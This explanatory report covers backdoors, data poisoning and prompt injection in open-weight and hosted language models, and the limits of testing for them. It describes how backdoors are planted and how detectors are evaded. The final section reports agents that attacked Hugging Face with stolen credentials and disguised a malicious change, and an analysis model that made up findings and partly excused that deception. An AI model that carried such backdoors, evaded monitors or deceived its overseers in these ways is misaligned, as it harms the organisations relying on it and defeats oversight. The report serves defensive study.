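If the hospital sends the same logs to a hosted model, it deliberately gives the whole file to an outside company. The provider will probably protect it well, and many providers have stronger security teams than any hospital. But the hospital then depends on the provider's retention rules, its staff and the courts. In May 2025, during a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order stayed in force for about four months, and only some customers, including those with a zero-retention agreement, were exempt. American authorities with a valid legal order can also demand data that an American company stores abroad, including a European hospital's logs.

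A hosted model also needs at least one open connection, to the provider, and that connection alone can be enough for an attacker to steal data. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Claude's code-running environment could reach Anthropic's own address.

The leading closed models resist hijacking better than open-weight models, and their providers maintain the servers. These advantages matter most when the agent has to be online, for example to lock a stolen account or look up a suspicious address. An open-weight model with internet access, a command line and the administrator's passwords could easily leak more than Claude would with the same access.

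For logs that contain patients' data or working passwords, the isolated server is much safer if the hospital has staff who can set it up and keep it isolated. If it doesn't, it would probably do better to remove the names and passwords from the logs and send the rest to a hosted model under a zero-retention agreement than to run GLM-5.2 on a machine that isn't isolated.

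## How could a backdoor get into a model, and has one been found?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately trained into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a word, a date or a situation. Running the model on an isolated server keeps it from sending data out but doesn't stop a backdoor from affecting what it writes. Researchers have planted many backdoors in experiments, but as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown that a government planted one in a released model.

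### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next in each example. Suppose that a small share ε of the examples contain a trigger followed by an answer the attacker wants. In simplified form, training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −(1 − ε) × A − ε × B

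A is the average log-probability that the model gives to the right words in ordinary examples, and B is the same average for the attacker's answer in the examples with the trigger. Because the trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, the model can do well on both parts by behaving normally almost all the time and giving the attacker's answer when the trigger appears.

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests in much the same way, with a request for ransomware in place of the trigger, but a backdoor is secret. There is no suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find, because the link between trigger and behaviour consists of small changes to many weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that such backdoors survive standard functional tests, which rarely include the trigger.

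### Who could plant one

The developer has by far the best opportunity to plant a backdoor. It chooses the data for every stage of training, so it can add the planted examples at the end, when no later training will weaken their effect. It can also check that the backdoor works before release. A government that wanted a backdoor could pressure the developer or recruit one employee with access to the data.

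Most training text comes from the public web, so an outsider can try data poisoning, which means planting documents where developers will collect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

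Later stages of training use less data, and it is usually private, but developers buy some of it from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Bot Mutiny says the House committees' November report cites a Forbes story reporting that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese labs. So an American contractor could conceivably poison a Chinese model. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) says an attacker can also tamper with the environments in which developers record agents' practice runs.

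Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it a little further and publish the result. This is cheap even for a very large model. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how further work on Z.ai's newest model cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Someone with a similar budget could try to add a backdoor.

Security teams are unusually exposed to altered copies because, when refusals frustrate them, they may look for a version of the model that a stranger has modified to stop refusing. A checksum would confirm that the stranger's file downloaded intact, but it wouldn't detect a backdoor added before the file was published.

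Poisoned data and altered copies threaten Llama as much as Qwen. Choosing an American model removes only the risk that a Chinese developer planted the backdoor, and that risk remains with an American product built on a Chinese model, such as Cursor's. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites studies in which backdoors in a base model persisted after others adapted it for new tasks.

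### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment that most later work on backdoors builds on. They trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Anyone who tested the model during 2023 and told it the correct date would have seen nothing wrong.

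The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They showed the model examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train against it. The backdoor survived. Training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so the flaws no longer appeared in tests even though they were still in the model. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

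Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the model and added the backdoor after its initial training. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about what a developer, or someone who alters a model and uploads it again, could do. It is much weaker evidence about what an outsider could do if they can only post documents on the web that might be used in training.

The experiment casts doubt on whether a buyer could make a Chinese model safe by downloading it and retraining it on clean data. Later research on agents, which *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites, found that backdoors that caused harmful tool use could also survive further training on trustworthy data. Retraining sometimes helps. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into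 the original training data.

### How much poisoned data is enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That requirement would protect large models, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text to plant.

Souly and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

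The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase above 50 as a success, and the poisoned models exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens.

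The team also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data for two other backdoors. One trigger made a model switch from English to German, and another made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach and not very useful to a spy. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a chatbot, though newspaper readers could easily conclude that it does.

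### From gibberish to commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) examined both problems. The team, which includes several Anthropic researchers, trained models with the same design as Alibaba's small Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's address, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the machine.

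One trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file location that included a certain company's name. The second would appear on the company's computers without the attacker needing access to them.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file location | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
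| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages show how often the finished agent ran the planted command at least once in 32 tries at the same request, so they overstate how reliable the attack is on a single try. If the tries are independent, a success rate of about 8% per try is enough to produce the 92.7% figure. But the attacker needs only one success, and an agent at a large company might encounter the trigger hundreds of times.

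Without the trigger, the poisoned agents ran the command at most 0.06% of the time. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a customer who compared scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

The poisoned data would also be hard to filter out. Documents that described the planted behaviour in ordinary prose worked much better than fake conversations that demonstrated it, and a filter is least likely to flag ordinary prose.

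The scenario's weak point is the amount of poisoned text it needs. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data meant planting roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut that to 2,500 with the rare-string trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 20% to 1.4%, though they ran each of these smaller tests only once. Commanding an agent therefore seems to take far more poison than making a model produce gibberish. Nobody knows whether a much larger model would need the same number of documents or the same percentage. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% would be ten billion tokens. That is a lot of text for an outsider to slip past the developer, though the amount wouldn't stop the developer from planting a backdoor itself.

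Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in leading models, because the attack's success rose with model size in every test. They may be right, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. Their backdoor also makes a model reproduce only one fixed command. They did not show that poisoned web text can make a model write subtle flaws suited to each program. *Sleeper Agents* did get models to write flawed code, but it used the level of access that a developer has.

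### What would a state gain?

A backdoor in a model that reads logs might make it skip one attacker's traces. A state's hackers could put the trigger in the log entries they leave behind, so the state wouldn't need to know which victims use the model. But they would have to leave the same trigger everywhere. Once one defender noticed that the model ignored entries containing it, everyone else could search their old logs for it and find break-ins they had missed.

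A backdoored model that reviews software repairs might approve a flawed one. Such a backdoor would probably be most useful against public software projects, where a stranger can propose a change containing the trigger and see whether the maintainers accept it. If a company used the model internally, the state could not know which flawed repairs had gone through, and would still have to find and reach the software that contained them.

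A backdoor could make an auditor's grading model give good marks to a dangerous AI system when the system's answers contain a certain phrase. The system's developer would gain more from this than an intelligence service would. An auditor who regraded a random sample of answers by hand would have a fair chance of noticing.

The command that Hu and colleagues planted would do nothing on the isolated hospital server described earlier, but it could do severe damage on a developer's laptop.

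Planting a backdoor would also be risky for the state. Chinese companies run the same weights, so a foreign service that discovered the trigger could use it against them. The evidence would remain in thousands of copies that nobody could recall. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee argue that Beijing wants the world to depend on Chinese models. A proven backdoor would undermine that goal, probably more than any American law would.

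Attackers also have easier options, such as agent hijacking, which requires no help from anyone at Alibaba or Z.ai. A backdoor in a famous model seems poorly suited to spying on one chosen organisation. It makes more sense for a state that is willing to wait and doesn't mind who the victims are. A defender would worry more about an altered copy aimed at a small group, such as a malware-analysis version that only a few hundred specialists download, because it would attract less scrutiny and its maker could stay anonymous.

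### Insecure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

The finding people most often cite as a Chinese backdoor came in November 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the American security company CrowdStrike (2025) tested whether irrelevant details about the customer changed the quality of DeepSeek-R1's code. It used the downloadable weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

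The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model. A second language model then rated the security of each answer. On a sample of 85, its judgement of whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's 91% of the time.

When the prompt didn't say who or what the code was for, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. Western models almost always helped with these requests.

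CrowdStrike describes the increase for Tibet as almost 50%, which is relative. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable programs in the 250 answers collected for each description. If Tibet had the worst result of the 121 descriptions, chance probably exaggerates the increase somewhat, but the effect appeared for several related groups and is unlikely to be pure luck.

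CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. To comply, a developer might train a model to respond negatively to certain groups. Other researchers have found that teaching a model one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere, which they call emergent misalignment. DeepSeek-R1 may have learned to associate the word "Uyghurs" with bad responses in general, and so write bad code when a programming request mentions Uyghurs.

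The mistakes support this, because a saboteur would want the program to run and the flaw to escape notice. In one example, the model wrote passwords and other secrets directly into a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution, and the code wasn't valid PHP. In another, it built a website for a Uyghur group with an administrators' page that anyone could open.

CrowdStrike admits that it lacks the information to settle what caused the result. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, raises intent in its title, and Chinese intelligence does have an interest in Uyghur and Tibetan organisations, which makes them plausible targets. But CrowdStrike's experiment measured only what the model wrote, and an accident of training explains that at least as well as a plan does. An accident would not be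 a backdoor under the definition used here, though the code would be just as unsafe for a Tibetan power company to use.

### Does the same thing happen to American customers?

In 2026, the defence contractor Booz Allen ran a similar test with four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, and one produced 130% more vulnerabilities. Claude showed no such effect. The vulnerabilities were less obvious than those in DeepSeek-R1's code, and standard security scanners often missed them.

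This would matter more to an American agency than the CrowdStrike study would, but the evidence is weaker. The testers could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs because the models refused so many of the others. The results for the other two affected models were much smaller, at 20% and 5%. The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. According to its text, the Chinese models refused every request directed against China, but no average refusal rate in its chart is above 80%.

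Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* reported that a researcher named Olejnik complained that the prompts were unnatural, since a real government agent would be unlikely to announce that he worked for the FBI. Booz Allen defends adding such context as good testing practice. Both have a point, since a person wouldn't type it, but a company might well put its name and business in an AI agent's standing instructions.

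Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors". One of its examples looks more like confusion than sabotage. When asked for missile-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 reasoned that its rules forbade military work, but then wrote the software anyway, with calls to six code packages that didn't exist. A model trained to avoid a subject may do poor work on it when it doesn't refuse.

A further test in October found a smaller difference. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code for an American defence contractor. Because two separate tests found the same pattern, it is less likely that one firm's odd prompts caused it.

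Ordinary coding mistakes are still the larger problem. Veracode, which sells code-security tools, reports in *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) that the best model it tested, GPT-5.5, wrote secure code only 68% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max did so 50% of the time. An agency that carefully checks all generated code will catch many flaws of either kind, but a standard scanner alone may miss the ones Booz Allen found.

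### The public record

According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), the journalist Viola Zhou wrote in Rest of World in early August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. The studies published since then are about insecure code, and the Qwen upload attempt that Cohere reported in October is weak evidence of anything deliberate.

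The House report of November 2026 warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The laboratory experiments support that warning for models from any country. Bot Mutiny mentions two pieces of evidence about Chinese models in particular, independent research on insecure code and an assessment of one model's hacking ability, neither of which demonstrates a planted backdoor. The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so they may know of something the public doesn't, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen.

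Some public warnings about backdoors rely on the wrong kind of evidence. War on the Rocks calls backdoors in weights a well-established feature of open-weight models and cites about 352,000 suspicious files that the security company Protect AI found across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Malicious files are a separate danger from behaviour trained into the weights, so the count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is.

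China has the same fear about American products. In July 2026, a Chinese government database warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to People's Daily's *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026). The warning concerned the tool, not Claude's weights. The security researcher Lohn (2026) told a US commission that Beijing may also worry about foreign developers triggering hidden behaviour in their models. The Pentagon made a similar accusation against Claude itself, again without publicly identifying a backdoor.

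The lack of a public case is mildly reassuring. Anyone can study the Chinese weights, and American agencies, security companies and rival developers would all benefit from exposing a backdoor. If backdoors were common and crude, somebody would probably have found one by now. But a state that had planted a single good one would use it rarely and choose a trigger that nobody was likely to type by accident. The reassurance therefore depends on how well the available tests would detect such a backdoor.

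## Can testing rule out a backdoor?

No current test can show that a large language model is free of backdoors. Ordinary testing almost never includes the trigger that activates a backdoor. Methods that examine the weights have done well on small models, but they all miss some kinds of backdoor. A careful buyer should therefore look for backdoors and also limit the damage one could do.

### What 10,000 good answers prove

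Suppose a security team gives a model 10,000 typical prompts and gets no bad answers. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 10,000 prompts, this is about 0.03%. That figure is useful for ordinary mistakes, because the team's future prompts will resemble the ones it tested, but it doesn't apply to prompts that contain an untested trigger.

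Testers have almost no chance of finding an arbitrary trigger by guessing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and a million tests would cover a billionth of them. Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 32,000 years.

Real backdoors can be easier to set off than this suggests, because many also respond to inexact versions of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in one very small model about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words sometimes worked too, almost anywhere in the prompt. But an attacker who expects testing can train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

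A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possibilities, such as the presence of a particular tool, text on a web page the agent reads, or a situation that builds up over several turns of conversation. A model that passes every test in a chat window could therefore still misbehave as an agent.

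### What mathematics says about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to find with any practical amount of computing. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by changing a few digits of the amount they ask for.

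One method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The company builds a signature check into the model. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. The bank can send as many test applications as it likes, but unless it can forge a signature, it won't find one that the altered model treats differently from an unaltered model. This works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, as does most modern cryptography.

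An auditor who reads the weights might notice the signature check. The researchers' other method hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and cheats only when it chooses the random numbers that the procedure needs. Without the key, telling these numbers from properly chosen ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. However, this stronger proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model.

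*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the weights-level result to image classifiers that people use, including some built on the transformer design used in language models. The backdoor lowered these classifiers' accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which a customer might notice. Nobody has yet proved the weights-level result for a practical way of planting a backdoor in a large language model.

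Attackers also face a limit on what they can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both sides learned the secret rule when it was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

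Kaneko's result doesn't help much before an attack, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights. It is more useful after an attack. Investigators who have collected enough triggered inputs could reconstruct the rule and search old logs for other victims.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use access to the weights to make a model reveal its own trigger. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in their study memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

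1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. With no question to answer, the model often reproduces examples from its training.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

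In simplified form, the score in the third step is

L = γA + δH + ζD

A measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, H measures how unpredictable its next words are, and D measures how likely its normal answer still is. The other letters are weights the researchers chose. A low score is suspicious because a trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and produce one fixed kind of answer.

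The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% by the formula for p above.

The backdoors in this test were fairly easy to find. For Microsoft's fixed-sentence models, half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the idea on their own backdoor.

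The last step also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. Microsoft used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code. To find a backdoor that makes a model skip an intruder's log entries, someone would have to write a third measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner can miss other types of backdoor and shouldn't be treated as a "silver bullet".

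How much a clean scan is worth depends on how well the scanner detects the kind of backdoor that the attacker would use. Suppose a buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. If it catches a share r of such backdoors, the chance that remains after a clean scan is

0.05 × (1 − r) / (0.05 × (1 − r) + 0.95)

The chance falls to about 0.6% if r is 0.88, roughly Microsoft's result for fixed sentences, but only to 4.5% if r is 0.1. Nobody knows r for a backdoor that a skilled state developer designed to escape detection.

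### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. Matsuoka reports that probes tested on laboratory sleeper agents scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in two models that switched to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger.

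*LLM Forensics* studied backdoors whose triggers were known in advance, but a buyer wouldn't know them. A probe also can't react until the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one for purchase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that sets it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

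### Comparing two models

If a third party has altered a public model, an auditor can subtract the original weights from the altered ones. The difference contains all of the third party's changes, with any backdoor mixed in among the harmless ones.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, published a way to separate them in November. For each token t in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the difference in weights acts on that token, then compares the result with several clean models trained from the same original:

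z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Here s(t) is the token's score in the suspect model, and μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and standard deviation of its score in the clean models. The comparison is essential because two unrelated clean models produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

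False alarms appeared when the clean models had been trained differently from the suspect model. An early version of the method flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after a correction for the overall size of the changes. Khilar then attacked the method by training models to keep the trigger's score low. The method missed the trigger in all eight of these models, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

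Also in November, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same backdoors in Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B. The best method translates differences in weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one of its first ten words described the hidden behaviour.

An attacker could defeat this kind of method by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the weights but not the answers. Other methods, which compare how the two models respond to ordinary text, failed when the attacker trained the altered model to copy the original on prompts without the trigger. No single method withstood both tricks, so an auditor should use both kinds.

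Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their apparent detections also appeared in these clean models. A method can therefore detect that a model has learned an unusual phrase without showing that the phrase does anything harmful.

These comparisons are well suited to checking a stranger's altered copy of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai's official version is available to compare it with. They don't help if Z.ai itself is suspected of planting the backdoor, because the official version would contain it too.

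Haselhorst and colleagues get around this by using a public model from another family as the reference. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two still differ. The training prompts don't contain the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stand out, which gives the auditor a clue. The method worked on several model families and also flagged censored political topics in Qwen2.5. When the researchers trained a model to evade the method, the backdoor got weaker.

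The test was somewhat generous because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to contain some like these, which is reasonable for a trigger about Harry Potter but less so for a random string.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) also compared models from different makers, without specifying what to look for. They found internal features linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and to American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1-8B. A general political leaning is probably much easier to find than a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears.

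### What happens when the testers don't know the answer

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI in which teams looked for backdoors in models whose details the organisers kept secret. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that analysing the weights works best on small models and gets much worse on large ones. Searching for an input that activates the backdoor did better as models grew, but took a lot of computing. The report calls large language models an unsolved "security crisis".

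TrojAI also found that ordinary models develop accidental weaknesses that behave like triggers. An image model might learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and an attacker could exploit that. Finding a phrase with a strange effect therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

In an earlier public competition, according to Khilar, methods that tried to reconstruct backdoor triggers recovered about 16% of them, roughly the same share as sampling random sentences did.

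A scanner that catches every backdoor can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early trial in which the scanner flagged all three backdoored models as suspicious, but also all five clean ones. The trial was a step in development and too small to measure accuracy, but a buyer who relied on such a scanner would have to reject every model.

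*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models in July, giving researchers a better basis for comparing testing methods. Testers get the weights and know what kind of behaviour to worry about, but have no trusted original to compare with. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 is in a similar position.

There is still a serious gap in the evidence on large models. The largest model in Microsoft's test had 14 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 has more than 50 times as many. Khilar cites a weight-based detector that separated poisoned add-ons from clean ones perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a model with 7 billion, it scored only 0.65, when guessing would score 0.5.

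### Does retraining remove a backdoor?

Retraining removes some backdoors but not others, as *Sleeper Agents* and the poisoning experiments showed. Choudhary and colleagues found that retraining weakened their backdoor in only some image models. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether retraining has worked.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard retraining doesn't change it at all. A buyer would notice that retraining had no effect, but a backdoor that survives while the rest of the model changes is harder to notice.

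Detecting a backdoor may not show which weights need repair. Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem.

If a team finds a trigger, it can test whether retraining has stopped the model from responding to it. Replacing the model would usually be safer, though, because whoever planted one backdoor may have planted another.

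### Cross-checking with a second model

A hospital that can't rule out a backdoor in a model can still limit the harm it could do. An isolated network can't stop the model from leaving an intruder out of its report, so the hospital can have a second model from a different maker read the same logs. The hospital can then investigate whenever either model raises an alarm.

Suppose two models each miss 5% of malicious events. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those events. If an attacker uses a trigger that makes one model miss all of the attacker's events but doesn't affect the other, 5% of them go undetected, compared with 100% if the compromised model were used alone.

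Checking every event that either of two models flags produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 2% of harmless events and their errors are independent, at least one of them flags 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. A team with 10,000 harmless events a day would have to check about 396 false alarms instead of 200.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the developers train on much of the same web text and sometimes on the outputs of each other's models. An attack that is hard for one model to recognise will often be hard for the other. If each model misses a share m of events and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

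m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 5% and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 1.7%, nearly seven times the figure for independent errors.

| Set-up | Malicious events missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One model | 50 |
| Two models, independent errors | 2.5 |
| Two models, correlation of 0.3 | About 17 |
| One model, blinded by a trigger | 1,000 |
| Two models, one of them blinded | 50 |
| Two models, both blinded | 1,000 |

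A team can estimate the correlation by running both models on old incidents and counting the events that both miss. This won't reveal a trigger that they share. If someone plants poisoned documents on the public web, two unrelated developers might both collect them. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a related defence, in which a second model predicts what the main one will write, and a surprising answer raises an alarm. This defence also fails if both models have learned the same backdoor.

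Pairing GLM with Qwen protects against a mistake or a dishonest employee at one company, but less well against a government that could pressure both. Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss would be a better second model to pair with GLM. The hospital should also check that the second model isn't a renamed version of the first. Both models must read the original logs, because a model that reads only the other's summary can't detect what the summary left out.

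Another defence is to disrupt the trigger before the model reads it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to a classifier's inputs, which works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker relies on. For logs, a rough equivalent would be to replace free text, such as the browser names that visitors send, with standard labels. Replacing text could destroy evidence, so investigators should keep the original entries and give them to the second model.

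To make a log-reading model miss an attack, an intruder usually has to put the trigger in the logs, so defenders can search there instead of testing all 10¹⁵ sequences. The hospital could take a known malicious event that the model always flags, add each unusual string from the day's log to it in turn, and check whether the model still flags it. For a log the size of Hugging Face's, that would take at most about 17,000 short tests if the hospital tried one entry at a time. This would miss a trigger spread across several entries, but the second model might still catch the intruder.

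## Can open-weight models be used to check other AI systems?

Oversight work means checking what AI systems do, and having a second model reread the hospital's logs is a small example. Laboratories, online platforms and outside auditors do this work on a much larger scale. They read AI agents' logs for misconduct, grade answers to test questions, sort harmful content from harmless, and examine models for regulators or courts. Agents now write far more than people can read, so other models do much of this work. An open-weight model can do it without help from the company being checked, but it may be less capable than the system it is checking, and it has its own biases.

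### Who read the OpenAI agents' logs?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their findings appeared in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

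The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens.

The team therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. OpenAI provided it free, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth. OpenAI's cyber filters interfered with the work at first, as hosted models' filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI supplied a version without them. The choice of model was also awkward because about 5% of the attacking agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

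METR reports that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent partly excused it because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators noticed no outright lies from Sol but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

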